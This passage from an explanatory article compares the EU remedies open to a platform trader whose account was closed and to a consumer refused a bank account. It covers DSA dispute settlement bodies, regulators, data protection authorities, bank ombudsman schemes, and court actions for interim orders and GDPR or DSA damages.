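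The bodies reply that people should not need money to get a review. Impress Dispute Resolutions adds that platform funding keeps it independent of complainants and governments. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms can cut their bills by moderating better, and can use reasoned decisions to find faults in their rules and software.

A dispute settlement body's fees must be reasonable and may not exceed its costs, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded #8* (2025). This limits what the body can gain from taking more cases, though it still needs enough of them to cover salaries and rent. User Rights declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, and Appeals Centre Europe upheld the platform in 41% of the cases it reviewed, so these bodies do not appear to accept every case and always side with the user.

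The incentive that Sullivan and colleagues describe is real, but nobody has yet shown that it makes decisions worse. They call for empirical study. A refundable €10 charge would hardly deter Tomasz, though it might deter someone who wants a single comment restored. The charge would not solve the larger problem of missing files, because only the platforms can send them.

### What regulators can order

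**Digital Services Coordinators.** Under Article 53 DSA, Tomasz can complain for free to the coordinator in his own country, which passes the complaint on if the platform has its EU base elsewhere. For many large platforms, that base is in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act complaints process* explains that the Irish coordinator first checks whether the complaint is valid and whether another authority is responsible. The coordinator can then ask both sides for information, serve a compliance notice, open an investigation or dismiss the complaint. The document gives no fixed deadline and does not list restoring a user's account as a possible action.

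Coordinators can order a platform to end an infringement and fine it. The Commission has similar powers over very large platforms. These powers are better suited to changing a platform's procedures than to deciding one dispute. The commitments the Commission obtained from Meta in November 2026 will give all EU users a better appeal form but do not reopen anyone's account.

**Data protection authorities.** Mehret and Tomasz can complain to a data protection authority for free under Article 77 GDPR. The authority can inspect the company's records and order the company to answer an access request, correct false data or stop an unlawful form of automated decision-making. If the authority does not report on progress or the outcome within three months, the person can take the authority to court. The authority does not have to finish its investigation in that time, and cross-border cases can take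 years.

A data protection authority cannot award damages, and the GDPR gives it no power to make a bank accept a customer. Fines like the one against the Berlin bank do not go to the applicant. For Mehret, an order to disclose or correct a fraud marker would be more useful than a fine.

### Complaint schemes for bank customers

Mehret has no equivalent of the right to choose among certified bodies across the EU. In consumer disputes generally, companies can decide whether to take part in out-of-court settlement unless EU or national law requires it, according to a Commission statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2023). In 2023, the Commission proposed requiring companies at least to reply within 20 working days. The consumer organisation BEUC (2025) objected to letting dispute bodies treat a company's silence as a refusal to take part.

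Bank customers are somewhat better off, because the Payment Accounts Directive requires member states to provide an out-of-court procedure for disputes about the rights it creates, including the right to a basic account. The procedure and its force vary by country:

- In the Netherlands, Mehret can go to Kifid, the complaints institute for financial services, after complaining to the bank. It is free for consumers, but its ruling binds the bank only if the bank has agreed to binding rulings.
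- In Ireland, the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman issues decisions that bind the bank, subject to an appeal to the High Court.
- In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin can order a bank to open a basic account.
- In France, the central bank can designate a bank that must provide basic services to someone whom another bank has refused.

Mehret could be in a stronger position than Tomasz if she lived in Germany or France, where an authority can get her an account. Her remedy depends on where she lives, though, and the strongest remedies cover basic accounts, not the ordinary current account she first applied for. Dutch financial supervisors can examine how a bank treats its customers, but they generally do not settle individual disputes.

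The DSA also requires platforms to publish how many disputes went to outside bodies, how they ended and how often the platform complied. Researchers can therefore see that Meta rarely carries out User Rights' decisions. Banks have no such duty, so nobody can compare them in the same way.

### Courts, interim orders and damages

A court can order remedies that the other routes often cannot, such as making a platform restore an account or a bank keep one open. In urgent cases, a judge can order this temporarily, as in the October ruling that kept the Gazprom company's account at ING open. Mehret would be asking for more, because opening a new account would change the existing situation, but she could ask for a restricted account until the court decides.

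A Polish case is closer to Tomasz's. SIN, an organisation that teaches people to reduce the risks of drug use, sued Facebook in 2019 after losing pages and groups. Within weeks, a Warsaw court temporarily barred Facebook from removing more and ordered it to preserve the deleted material so that it could be restored if SIN won. SIN won at first instance in March 2024, almost five years after it sued. The case relied on Polish civil law because the DSA did not exist when it began. For Tomasz, an early order to preserve his customer reviews could matter as much as the final judgment.

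A trader may have to sue in Ireland if the platform is based there and its terms require it, because the EU rule that lets consumers sue at home does not protect traders. But Article 79 of the GDPR lets him bring GDPR claims where he lives. In the Netherlands, Mehret can ask a court to enforce her right of access or correction without hiring a lawyer to file the request.

Under Article 82 GDPR, a person can claim compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm, such as distress. The claimant must prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link. The damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, as the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Awards can be small, as in January 2025, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld €500 for a customer whose mobile phone company had unlawfully reported a disputed debt to SCHUFA. Mehret could make a similar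 claim if a false fraud marker harmed her, and add any costs she can prove, such as a fee for late rent.

Article 54 DSA lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a provider's breach of the DSA. Suppose Tomasz normally sells eight bicycles a month, earning €150 on each, but sells only three a month elsewhere while his account is closed. After three months, he has lost €2,250. To recover it, he has to show a breach as well as a mistake. If the platform judged his listings carefully but wrongly, and reversed its decision as soon as it saw the receipts, it may not have breached the DSA. If it ignored his complaint for two months, he has a much better claim, at least for the sales he lost after it should have answered.

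### Choosing a route

| Route | Open to | Cost to the user | Speed | Binding force | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified dispute settlement body | Tomasz | Currently free | 90 days, or up to 180 | None | Depends on the platform |
| Digital Services Coordinator or Commission | Tomasz | Free | No fixed deadline | Can bind the platform, but rarely decides one account | Can demand information |
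| Data protection authority | Both | Free | News within three months; a decision can take years | Binding on the use of data, subject to appeal | Can inspect records and systems |
| Kifid | Mehret | Free | Usually months | Only if the bank has agreed | Mainly what the two sides submit |
| Court, interim order | Both | Court fees, usually a lawyer | Often weeks | Binding until the court changes it | Limited by the short procedure |
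| Court, full case | Both | Highest, partly recoverable | Often years | Binding, subject to appeal | Can order disclosure |

Using a free route does not prevent Tomasz or Mehret from using the others. Tomasz could go to a dispute settlement body and make an access request under the GDPR now. If the platform has not responded after a few weeks and he is still losing sales, it may be worth paying to seek an interim order. Mehret should first claim a basic account in writing, because the bank's answer will give Kifid or a judge a specific refusal to examine. If her bank has recorded a false suspicion of fraud and will not correct it, she will also need the data protection authority or a court.
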